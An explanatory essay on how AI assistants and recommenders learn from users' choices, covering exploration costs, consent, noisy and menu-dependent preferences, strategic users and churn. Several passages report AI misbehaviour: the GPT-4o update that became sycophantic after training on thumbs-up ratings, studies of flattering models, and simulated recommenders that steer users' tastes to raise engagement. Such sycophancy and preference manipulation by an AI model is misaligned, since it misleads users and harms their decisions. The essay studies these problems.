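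Spreading the trials across many people reduces the loss to each. If one programmer sees all 100 doubtful suggestions, that person bears the entire expected loss of 5 units, but if 100 programmers see one each, the expected loss is 0.05 units per person. This works less well when tastes differ. If 10 percent of users would prefer two-line replies, testing short replies on everybody imposes a loss on the other 90 percent, who get nothing in return. Without any testing, though, the 10 percent keep getting answers they don't want.

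The company's own expenses are a poor guide to how much it should explore. It has to pay raters, but trials with users cost it almost nothing, at least until users start to leave. One ChatGPT user wrote in a forum post titled *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, "I do not want to be doing testing for you for free," and reported deleting the chat whenever a comparison appeared. A single post doesn't show how common this view is, but for some users a comparison is a much greater burden than 30 seconds of reading.

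*Constraining Participation* (2024) argues that people who use products like ChatGPT are also participants in their development. If so, there is a good case for asking for their consent first. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) shows that consent can be obtained at scale. Its developers collected 501,003 comparisons inside two apps, one for chatting with characters and one for everyday tasks, and report that users gave explicit consent. Side-by-side comparisons at least make the experiment visible, whereas a user who receives a single experimental answer cannot tell that the assistant had predicted another would be better.

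Requiring consent can bias the data, because the people who agree may differ from those who don't. If impatient users opt out, a company will test short replies mainly on patient people, who may need them least. The impatient users are then missing from the data, much as low bidders are.

Users given a switch to turn exploration on and off might also rarely turn it on when exploration would be most useful. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) tested such a switch for recommendations, with language models simulating users. When the system had only ten of a user's past choices, the simulated users preferred lists of ten recommendations without exploration 62 percent of the time. When it had 50, they preferred lists with exploration 61 percent of the time. The system's experiments were apparently less appealing when it had little data about a user, which is also when it has the most to learn. Simulated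 preferences are weak evidence about real people, but the pattern is plausible.

### Budgets and raters

A developer can also cap the loss by using a conservative bandit, a learning system which guarantees that its total benefit so far is always at least a fixed share of what the usual option would have provided. Suppose the share is 99 percent, a usual answer is worth 1 and an untested one might be worth nothing. The assistant must then give 99 usual answers before its first experiment. If the untested answer could do nine times as much harm as a usual answer does good, the assistant must give 999 usual answers first. The guarantee therefore rightly delays or prevents experiments that could do severe harm.

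The wording of such a limit matters. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) describes meeting safety constraints during learning as a largely unresolved problem. One constraint it studies limits the long-run average of a quantity such as harm. A disaster in the first week has no effect on an average over unlimited time, so the system can satisfy this constraint even if it did serious damage while learning. A limit on the total across all users has a similar weakness. With 1,000 users, a guarantee of 99 percent of the total benefit could still leave ten with none, so protecting each person requires a separate limit for each.

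Starting with raters makes the most sense where errors are dangerous. A rater who reads a wrong answer about drug doses won't take the drug, so no helpfulness is lost, and the developer pays for the rater's time. Raters may misjudge what users want, but a developer can still use their judgments to decide which experiments are worth users' time. Agnihotri proposes a method that starts from comparisons by raters of varying competence, estimates how much to trust each rater, and then continues learning from live feedback. Starting this way substantially reduced the loss during the live phase.

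The break-even example shows why. At a 5 percent probability that programmers would accept the hidden suggestions 40 percent of the time, the test needed about 530 later occasions to break even. Suppose the developer first consults raters, and a favorable verdict is five times as likely at a true acceptance rate of 40 percent as at 20 percent. A favorable verdict raises the probability to about 21 percent, and the test then breaks even after fewer than 30 occasions. An equally strong unfavorable verdict lowers the probability to about 1 percent and raises the number of occasions to about 3,000, so a developer with few users could reasonably decide not to test the suggestions on them.

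## Mistakes, menu effects and the meaning of a refusal

The fifth premise is that people choose the way the system's model assumes. In the auction theory, a bidder has a stable value for the item, makes the bid that serves them best and knows what the seller is offering. Real bidders can violate these assumptions too, but an assistant's users have less reason to be careful, because they often choose within seconds and with no money at stake.

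### What random errors reveal

A system that learns from choices depends on random errors, because their frequency shows how strong a preference is. Suppose all users have the same tastes. If they never made mistakes, they would always pick answer A over answer B, whether A was slightly better or far better. With the noise in the Bradley–Terry formula, 52 percent pick A if its utility is 0.1 higher, and 88 percent if it is 2 higher. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that behavior with this kind of noise can reveal far more about a person's goals than perfectly rational behavior.

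When nearly everyone picks the same answer, we again learn little from their choices about how strongly they prefer it. The table shows how many choices it takes to estimate a difference in utility with a typical error of 0.1.

| Difference in utility | Users who pick A | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 |

The strength of a preference matters when outcomes are uncertain. If one kind of answer is usually a little better than another but occasionally much worse, an assistant can't decide which to give without knowing how much better and how much worse.

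### Decision times

People tend to decide faster when they have a clear favorite. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this to recover some of the missing information. In their model, a person's leaning starts at zero and drifts toward the better option at a rate r, the difference in reward, with random wobbles along the way. The person chooses A when the leaning reaches 1 and B when it reaches −1. This gives

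P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r)) and average time = tanh(r) / r

The first formula is Bradley–Terry with a different unit of utility. If we count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, r is the average choice divided by the average time. When r rises from 3 to 4, the share choosing A rises from 99.8 to 99.97 percent, a difference that is hard to detect, but the average time falls by a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25.

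Most pairs of answers appear only once in real data, so there are no averages to divide. Sawarni and colleagues instead start with rough estimates of the rewards and times, then refit the rewards with a formula in which small errors in those estimates nearly cancel out. They prove that when rewards are linear in an option's features, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows much more slowly. Their method also did better in experiments, including one with a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, but they simulated all the choices and times with the same model that the method assumes.

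*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption, that a faster choice by the same rater usually means a stronger preference. On simulated data, its method needed only 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons as standard training. But response times did not help on MultiPref, a dataset of answers compared by 227 paid raters. The raters also had to grade and justify their choices, which may have hidden the link between time and preference. Agreement among the four raters who judged each pair was a better guide to strength of preference, and using it raised the score on a separate test by 3 percentage points.

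Response times might work better for a choice between two short suggestions. With longer answers, much of the time goes into reading, and a user who takes a minute over a page may be a slow reader.

### Preferences that people make up on the spot

Noise averages out only if raters have a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often lack one when they judge unfamiliar or value-laden questions. Some have no opinion but answer because the task requires it. Others form an opinion on the spot that depends on the wording or on what they happen to be thinking about.

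Inconsistent answers alone don't prove this. The raters who repeated their comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with themselves 68 percent of the time. Someone with a stable preference who picks their favorite 80 percent of the time would also agree with themselves 68 percent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such variation can reflect a real but weak preference. They worry that the formula treats a missing preference, or one that changes with the wording, the same way.

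They also found that inconsistency was partly systematic. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts, and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors would mostly have averaged out. However, the filter may also have removed people with unusual but genuine views.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone reverses their choices. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI answers and explained why. In four trials each, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants failed to report 91 percent of these 200 swaps. One called a reply they had rejected "specific and accurate", although it had factual errors. This suggests that a system can't rely on users to correct its record of their choices. It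 doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because some explanations still described the answer the person had really picked.

Wu then trained reward models on data in which 30 percent of the choices had been deliberately reversed. The models learned almost nothing when the reversed choices were the closest comparisons, but reversing the clearest ones did little harm. The formula gets most of its information about strength from close comparisons, where people are also least likely to make the same choice again.

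### Telling preferences from mistakes

The bidder model also assumes that people act in their own interest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could learn without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. A person's policy π is what they would do in every situation, so

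p(R) = π

We can observe a user's policy π, which describes what they choose, but we want to know their reward function R, which describes what they want. Suppose a user always picks page-long answers over short ones. They may want long answers and choose well, want short answers and always choose wrongly, or have no preference and pick the longer answer out of habit. All three explanations fit every choice. In general, any reward function can produce the observed behavior when combined with some planner, the rule that turns rewards into choices.

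Neither more observations nor exploration can solve this problem, because it would remain even if we knew what the person would do in every situation. For example, offering a two-line reply shows whether the user takes it, but the result fits all three kinds of explanation.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't single out a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must reproduce the behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than one for the behavior itself. "This person wants to do exactly what they do" adds almost nothing to that program. A sensible explanation has to add details about the person's biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation,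 so that the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it, makes the program hardly any longer.

The results about these strange explanations have mathematical proofs that assume a reasonable programming language, but the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex rests on informal arguments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior. Auction theory makes a strong one by assuming that bidders bid well. Without it, a bid of 40 doesn't imply a value of 80, because a careless bidder with a value of 45 might make the same bid.

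Researchers have looked for weaker assumptions. Even before the impossibility result, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) specified certain biases and false beliefs and inferred them together with a person's preferences. A few observed actions often fit several explanations, but the method could predict which explanations human judges would find plausible.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn biases from data. They assumed either that people are close to optimal or that we know what people want in some tasks, so that their mistakes there reveal their biases. Either assumption avoids the impossibility result. In simulations, learning the biases helped somewhat, but errors in the neural network representing the planner outweighed the gain.

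Knowing a person's bias can help an observer infer their preferences. Chan and colleagues give the example of drivers in traffic. A far-sighted driver merges the same way whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted one starts to overtake only if they like speed. An observer who knows the driver is short-sighted can therefore tell which they prefer. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, most of the biases they tried could make behavior more informative than perfect rationality, if the observer modeled them correctly. But treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring their behavior altogether. Modeling the right type of bias with the wrong strength still did better than assuming noise.

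An assistant can rule out the strangest explanations of people's choices with the mild assumption that people don't usually choose the opposite of what they want. It needs the same assumption to learn from words, since saying "shorter, please" is also behavior. But the assumption isn't enough to tell whether a tired programmer accepts a suggestion because it is good or because pressing Tab is easy.

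### When the menu changes the choice

According to the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds of picking A over B don't depend on what else is available. Psychologists have found several exceptions.

In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes more people choose A. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between six dollars and an elegant pen, and 36 percent chose the pen. When the options also included a less attractive pen, only 2 percent chose it, but the share choosing the elegant pen rose to 46 percent.

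The compromise effect occurs when an option becomes more popular because a new one puts it in the middle. Simonson and Tversky asked people to choose between cameras priced at about $170 and $240, and half chose each. After the researchers added a camera for about $470, 57 percent chose the middle one, 22 percent the cheapest and 21 percent the most expensive.

The default effect is people's tendency to stay with the option they get if they do nothing. In a 2003 online experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. 42 percent agreed when they had to opt in, compared with 82 percent when they were donors unless they opted out.

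*DeepHalo* (2026) describes such effects by adding terms to an option's utility. The utility of option j in a menu S is

u_j(S) = v_j(∅) + Σ v_j({k}) + further terms for larger groups

where v_j(∅) is the option's own utility, and v_j({k}) is how much the presence of another option k raises or lowers it. The sum runs over the other options in the menu. Bradley–Terry keeps only the first term. With ten options, the pairwise terms alone add 90 numbers to estimate, and a system learns nothing from choices about how option k affects the others until it offers k.

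Exploration can therefore disturb what it is meant to measure. Suppose users split evenly when offered a half-page answer and a full-page one. In 100 of 1,000 cases, the assistant adds a five-page report as an experiment, and users react like the camera buyers. In the 900 ordinary cases, users choose each answer 450 times. In the 100 experimental cases, they choose the full page 57 times and the half page 22 times. Fitting the formula to all the data gives the full page 0.07 more units of utility than the half page, though users like the two equally when they see only those two.

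That error is small because the experiment is rare. The estimate for the report is much less reliable because all the evidence for it comes from menus of three. The fitted formula predicts that 36 percent of users would pick the report over the half page. In the three-way choices alone, 21 people chose the report and 22 the half page, which suggests 49 percent. Both figures could be wrong for users who see only those two options.

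The safest way to test an option is to offer it in the setting where the assistant normally would. If the assistant usually gives one answer, that means giving the experimental answer alone. Side-by-side comparisons are easier on users, but they measure something slightly different.

The order of the options can also affect what people choose. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position. An assistant that always puts the experimental answer on the right may mistake an effect of position for a preference. It can prevent this by randomizing the order.

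A new option can also reverse a learning system's ranking of two others, even if nobody's opinion of those two has changed. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports this effect in simulations of standard preference training.

### Options people did not notice

A bidder knows which item is for sale, but a user may not notice every option on the screen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive, flashy one of two packs of peanuts and buys it. A robot that models the shopper as having considered both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

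Freedman and colleagues compare the options the person really had with the options the robot believes they had. In their class labels, A means that the best option across both lists was available to the person, and B means that it was only on the robot's list. The number shows how the lists differ. They tested each class in 24 simulated cases, in which a person demonstrated a route across a grid with patches of lava and a robot inferred what the person cared about. Regret is how much less reward the robot gets than one that knows the person's real options.

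| Class | Best option | The robot's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Available to the person | Lacks some real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Available to the person | Has extra options | −0.04 |
| A3 | Available to the person | Lacks some and has extra ones | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only on the robot's list | Has extra options | 0.23 |
| B3 | Only on the robot's list | Lacks some and has extra ones | 2.06 |

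The median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake often made no difference. It could also help by making the robot more confident of the truth, which is why some averages are negative. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases with very large regrets, the worst being 24.7.

In those cases, the person picked the best of several bad routes, but the robot's list included only better ones. The chosen route looked like the worst available, so the robot concluded that the person wanted to spend as long as possible in the lava. The same can happen in class B2 if the person, like the peanut shopper, knew of only one option.

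An assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose its records show that a user saw a two-line reply, a one-page reply and a two-page reply, and picked the longest. But the user's phone showed only the two-page reply, so their only alternative was no answer. The assistant might infer from its records that the user loves long answers, when they may hate them. Unlike the robot, the assistant knows what it sent, but it still has to find out what the user saw.

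Freedman and colleagues suggest it is usually safer to assume the person had many options, because a longer list is more likely to include something worse than the option chosen. This assumption doesn't protect against the peanut problem. They also propose checking with the person when a choice looks implausible, which seems better when a user appears to have picked the worst answer on the screen.

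### What a refusal can mean

A user who rejects or ignores a suggestion may dislike it, but they may also have missed it, been too busy to read it or not trusted the assistant enough to consider it. If they disliked it, the assistant should suggest something else. If they missed it, the same suggestion might work in a more visible place, and if they were busy, it might work an hour later. If they didn't trust the assistant, they may need to see its sources first.

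These cases can produce the same acceptance rate. A rate of 20 percent could mean that everyone read the suggestion and a fifth liked it, or that half read it and 40 percent of those liked it. The earlier test of hidden code suggestions showed them 100 times and kept them if programmers accepted at least 30. Suppose programmers overlook half of the suggestions and accept 40 percent of those they read. The test would then drop the suggestions about 99 percent of the time.

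This probably affects new kinds of suggestions most, because people have not yet learned to look for them or trust them. Experiments would then make withheld options seem worse than they are, and the system would go back to withholding them with more confidence.

More trials of the same kind don't help, but it can help to vary at random when a suggestion appears and how visible it is. If the acceptance rate doubles when the suggestion appears during a pause in typing, many of the earlier refusals were due to timing. The assistant can also occasionally ask why a user refused, though users who refused because they were busy will probably be too busy to answer.

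A missing rating can be as misleading as a refusal. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's chat characters often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. A model that predicted thumbs-up therefore scored wordy answers above clarifying questions, even though the questions may have made the good answers possible. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and friendly goodbyes are common. For these reasons, the team decided not to train its chat models directly on these predictions.

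### When people like what does not help them

In an auction, the seller wants revenue and bids are offers of money, so better bid data is directly useful. An assistant is supposed to help its users, and their choices are only indirect evidence of whether it does.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse.

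OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of users, and the results suggested they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive results. Missing data about withheld options can't explain this mistake, because users had received the new answers and reacted to them. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

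Later experiments measured how such answers affect people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either affirmed what they had done or did not. Another 804 people read answers about invented conflicts in which most human judges had thought the user was in the wrong. The table shows how the sycophantic answers changed people's ratings.

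| | Real conflicts | Invented conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +25% | +62% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% | −28% |

People also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. These are stated intentions, and some participants with real conflicts may have had nothing to apologize for. Still, a company that compared the two models by ratings or return visits would pick the sycophantic one.

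Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They examined cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over personal decisions, for example by writing complete messages to a romantic partner. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average. For some kinds of harm, approval was below average when there were signs the harm had actually occurred. Some users sent messages the assistant had written and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me."

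This suggests asking people again later, when they know how the advice turned out. Later ratings are harder to collect, and they don't reveal every problem. For example, someone who never apologized to a friend may not know that an apology would have worked.

Exploration can make this problem worse. Suppose users approve of 60 percent of candid answers and 66 percent of flattering ones. An assistant that rarely flatters may never discover the difference. One that tries each kind of answer 1,000 times almost certainly will, and if its goal is approval, it will then start flattering everyone.

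## When users change because the system is learning

The mistakes and menu effects described so far could occur even if each person chose only once. Someone who uses a system for months may also realize that it learns from their choices, and choose differently to influence it. Its offers may change their tastes, or they may give up on it. The auction theory behind the fifth premise leaves out all of this, because its bidders have fixed values and think about one auction at a time.

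### Bidders who hide their values

Suppose a bidder values an item at 80 in each of two weekly auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The bidder has one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The seller sets no reserve price in the first week, but in the second sets one equal to the bidder's first-week bid. If the first auction were the only one, the bidder would do best to bid 80.

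| First bid | Expected gain, week 1 | Expected gain, week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 60 | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| 40 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| 20 | 14 | 30 | 44 |

The best first bid is 40, half the bidder's value. A seller who worked this out could set the reserve at twice the first bid, but the bidder's best first bid would then be only 16.

Real sellers usually base reserves on many bids from many people, which weakens the incentive but does not remove it. In *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020) consider two bidders who draw new values between 0 and 1 for every auction. The seller always sets the reserve that would have earned the most on past bids. If both bidders bid their true values, the reserve settles at 0.5 and the seller earns 0.417 per auction on average.

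One bidder can lower the reserve to 0.378 by bidding that amount whenever their value is between 0.378 and 0.667. Their average gain rises from 0.083 to 0.109, and the seller's revenue falls to 0.383. The seller would earn 0.333 without a reserve, so a single dishonest bidder removes about 40 percent of the reserve's benefit. Slight dishonesty is tempting because the bidder's savings are proportional to the reduction in the reserve, while their losses from auctions they fail to win by underbidding are proportional only to its square.

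A seller with only one buyer is much worse off. The buyer can bid almost nothing, which lowers the reserve price until the seller earns almost nothing.

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh solve the problem for two or more bidders with two rules. First, the seller gives each bidder a personal reserve based only on the other bidders' past bids, so nobody can lower their own reserve by underbidding. Second, only the highest bidder can win, and if their bid is below their reserve, the item goes unsold.

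Without the second rule, bidders would have a reason to bid too high. Suppose the seller instead sold to the highest bidder among those who met their reserves. One of the two bidders could then bid 1 whenever their value was above 0.5. This would raise the other bidder's reserve to 1, exclude that bidder from every auction, and increase the first bidder's average gain by 50 percent.

With both rules in place, no bidder can gain by bidding dishonestly if the others bid honestly, and revenue approaches what a seller who knew the distribution of values could earn. The number of past auctions the seller needs on record to get within a fraction ε of that revenue grows roughly as 1/ε². The result assumes that bidders' values follow the same distribution, although small differences do little harm.

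One remaining weakness is that a bidder whose value is below their personal reserve can't win, so they have no reason to bid honestly rather than submit some other low bid. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh suggest setting all reserves to zero in a small, random share of auctions, without telling bidders which ones. Honest bidding then becomes the only best response, and the seller loses at most that share of the revenue. This is close to the mixing that Chawla and colleagues propose. A little exploration clearly helps here, but it doesn't help when there is a single buyer, because the seller has no other bids from which to set the reserve.

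An assistant could follow the first rule by using only other users' choices to decide what to offer each user. No user could then gain by misleading it, but it could never adapt to anyone's personal taste.

### Users who steer their recommendations

Users normally want an assistant to know what they like, unlike buyers, who want a seller to underestimate how much they value an item. Users may still choose something other than their favorite, because a choice affects both what they get now and what the system offers later.

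Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657. Participants listened to random songs in two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, and the others believed the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, some participants learned that the system would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others to how long they listened.

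Participants in the first of these groups liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the second. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, skipped more songs within the first five seconds and listened to each song for less time. The songs came from the same random pool for everyone, so differences in the music can't explain these results. Instructions about listening time reduced the number of likes and dislikes without mentioning rating songs, so participants were not merely doing what the instructions suggested.

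This behavior may help the system. Someone who skips quickly through songs and rates more of them may be teaching it more about their taste. But a system that treats all likes as simple signs of enjoyment will misread them, much as a seller who forgot the reserve would misread the bid of 55.6 in the earlier example. In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of participants said they acted strategically on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked to avoid seeing too many similar ones.

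Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, show that people can have a reason to change their behavior because a system is learning from it, even if the system's objective matches theirs exactly. In their model, a recommender first shows each user a mixture of content to learn what type of user they are, then recommends one kind of content. In one example, some content is mainstream and tends to appeal to everyone, some is for a majority and some is for a minority.

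Suppose minority users enjoy 90 percent of mainstream videos and 90 percent of videos made for their group, and have time for about one video on average while the system is learning. If they watch whatever they enjoy, there is a 19 percent chance that they will watch something mainstream but nothing made for their group. The system will then classify them as majority users and recommend videos they don't like. If later recommendations are worth twice as much as the learning phase, this risk lowers their enjoyment by 0.35 units on average. Skipping all mainstream videos avoids the risk and lowers their enjoyment by only 0.30 units, so they skip videos they would have enjoyed.

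A longer learning phase would remove the incentive to skip mainstream videos in this example. If users had time for three videos on average and the system kept the same rule, a user who skipped them would give up 0.90 to avoid a loss of only 0.43. More exploration therefore helps when it makes each choice matter less, but it makes matters worse when people believe a single reaction to an experiment will determine what they get for a long time.

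An assistant's users could easily believe that their choices now will change how it treats them later. Suppose a user in a hurry would save two minutes by taking a two-line reply today, but fears that the assistant will then shorten its next 20 answers, losing them a minute each time. They will turn down the short reply, and the assistant will record that they don't like short replies.

Haupt and colleagues propose three remedies. The system can assume that minorities are somewhat larger than they appear in its data, show more informative or better-liked content in the learning phase, or promise to ignore choices that reveal little about a user's type. The last works like an automatic private mode. In their survey of 100 TikTok users, about 60 percent said they did things to influence their feed, and around 30 percent said they would watch a wider range of content in a private mode. An assistant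 could similarly offer a "just this once" button, though the system would learn less from the choices users make with it.

### Paying for honest answers

Another approach is to pay people in a way that makes honesty worthwhile. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an electricity grid that needs households to use less power at certain times. Households find it hard to put a price on a colder room, so the grid operator asks each one to choose between two options at a time and estimates the household's costs from its choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.

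The VCG mechanism, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, pays each participant the amount their participation saves the others. Suppose one of two households has to turn off its heating for an hour, which would cost Ann 3 dollars and Ben 5. Ann turns hers off and receives 5 dollars, the cost Ben avoids. She would receive the same amount if she claimed her cost was 4, because her payment depends on Ben's cost and not on her own claim. If she claimed 6, Ben would be chosen instead and she would lose her profit of 2 dollars.

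In the proposal by Landolt and colleagues, the operator has only estimates of these costs, so a household might still gain a little by lying. The researchers prove that this possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so asking 100 times as many questions reduces it to about a tenth. During the questions, any payment is the same whichever option a household picks, so payments don't distort the answers. In simulations with 1,000 questions per household, the largest gain from overstating costs was 0.22 when the operator paid households their own estimated costs, but only 0.03 under VCG.

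More exploration helps here only because the payments have already removed most of the reason to lie. The guarantees also assume that costs are linear in known features and don't change, and that the operator knows how randomly people choose. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that VCG payments may not balance, so the operator may have to cover a deficit.

Such payments are unlikely to be worthwhile for an ordinary assistant. A short reply to one user does not make other users worse off, so the VCG payment would be zero. That is reasonable, because users already benefit from answering honestly as long as the assistant interprets their answers correctly. In the TikTok example, the system infers too much from too few choices, and payments would not fix that. Small payments for each choice might even attract people who click for the money without reading.

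Payments make more sense when many people have to share one setting. If an office assistant uses the same answer length for all employees, someone who slightly prefers short answers has a reason to claim that long ones are useless. Even then, asking people to rate a few real answers is probably easier than running a payment scheme. Paid raters have little reason to steer the result, because they usually don't receive the answers the system later gives. Carelessness is a bigger worry with them, and VCG was not designed to prevent it.

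### Offers that change what people want

People can also change without trying to influence the system. In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown model people whose choices from a menu depend partly on their earlier use of the platform, so a recommender's past offers can affect how people respond to later ones.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes gradually moved toward what they expected to be offered, because such tastes are easier to satisfy. Some tastes also made users more predictable, so a recommender could increase engagement by leading users toward those tastes. The researchers compared a recommender that maximized engagement one step at a time with one that planned ahead. They scored users' choices by the users' tastes at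 the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead did best when judged by the tastes it had helped create, but users with their original tastes would have slightly disliked its results. Training on all three scores mostly prevented this but reduced engagement somewhat. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender could do better by changing people's tastes, so it shows how a system could change them but doesn't measure how often real systems do.

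Learning what a person wants is difficult here because there may no longer be one right answer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob rates being shown this content at −100 at first, and at +100 once he believes the conspiracies. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, three showings are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so by that measure it should convert him.

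The original Bob would want the system never to show him such content, even if he became a believer, while the converted Bob would want it always to do so, even if he stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have.

Similarly, suppose a user dislikes two-line replies at first but would prefer them after a month. A company could identify both preferences by giving short replies to a random group for a month and measuring both reactions. But no amount of data would show which preference the assistant should serve. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. For example, a person who hates practicing the piano until they can play could also fit Bob's numbers, and most people would consider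 that change an improvement.

They compare eight possible goals for the system and find problems with all of them. Serving people's initial preferences could hold them to views they would otherwise outgrow. Serving their final preferences would reward the system for winning them over by any means. A system that ignores the future has less reason to manipulate people slowly, but it may still show them clickbait, which is rewarded immediately. The most cautious goal allows only actions that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out everything except doing nothing.

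Their definition of influence covers any change in how a person's preferences develop compared with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Exploration therefore counts as influence if an experimental offer shifts the person's taste at all. Offering options at random doesn't avoid this. Carroll and colleagues' earlier study treats tastes after random recommendations as an approximation of natural ones, but in the simulation those tastes also drifted, in the opposite direction from the tastes of users with engagement-maximizing recommenders.

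The length of a trial matters for the same reason. One two-line reply measures a user's first impression, whereas a month of them measures an acquired taste but also creates that taste in people who might not have wanted it. More exploration helps a company learn how its offers change people. For example, the method in the earlier study predicts these changes from past records and is more likely to work if the records come from many different recommenders. But exploration can't determine which tastes the system should serve, and it changes more people when more take part.

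### Users who leave

The closest counterpart to the bidder who never appears is a person who stops using an assistant because it serves them poorly. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users and always writes long answers. The 800 who like long answers rate their satisfaction at 8 out of 10, and the 200 who want short ones rate it at 3. Each month, 95 percent of the first group and half of the second group stay, and nobody new joins.

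| Month | Want long answers | Want short answers | Average satisfaction | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 7.0 | 7,000 |
| 1 | 760 | 100 | 7.4 | 6,380 |
| 2 | 722 | 50 | 7.7 | 5,926 |
| 3 | 686 | 25 | 7.8 | 5,562 |

Average satisfaction rises every month although no user is happier. The company could take this as evidence that long answers work well. If it had tested short answers at the start, 20 percent of users would have preferred them, but after three months only 3.5 percent would.

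The loss of users can speed up if the system keeps retraining on those who remain. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a system chooses one number for everybody. Half the users want −1 and half want 1, and a user's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the system's number and theirs. The best choice is 0, which gives everyone a dissatisfaction of 1. But if slightly more people leave the second group by chance, the best choice for those who remain moves toward the first group, so more of the second group leave.

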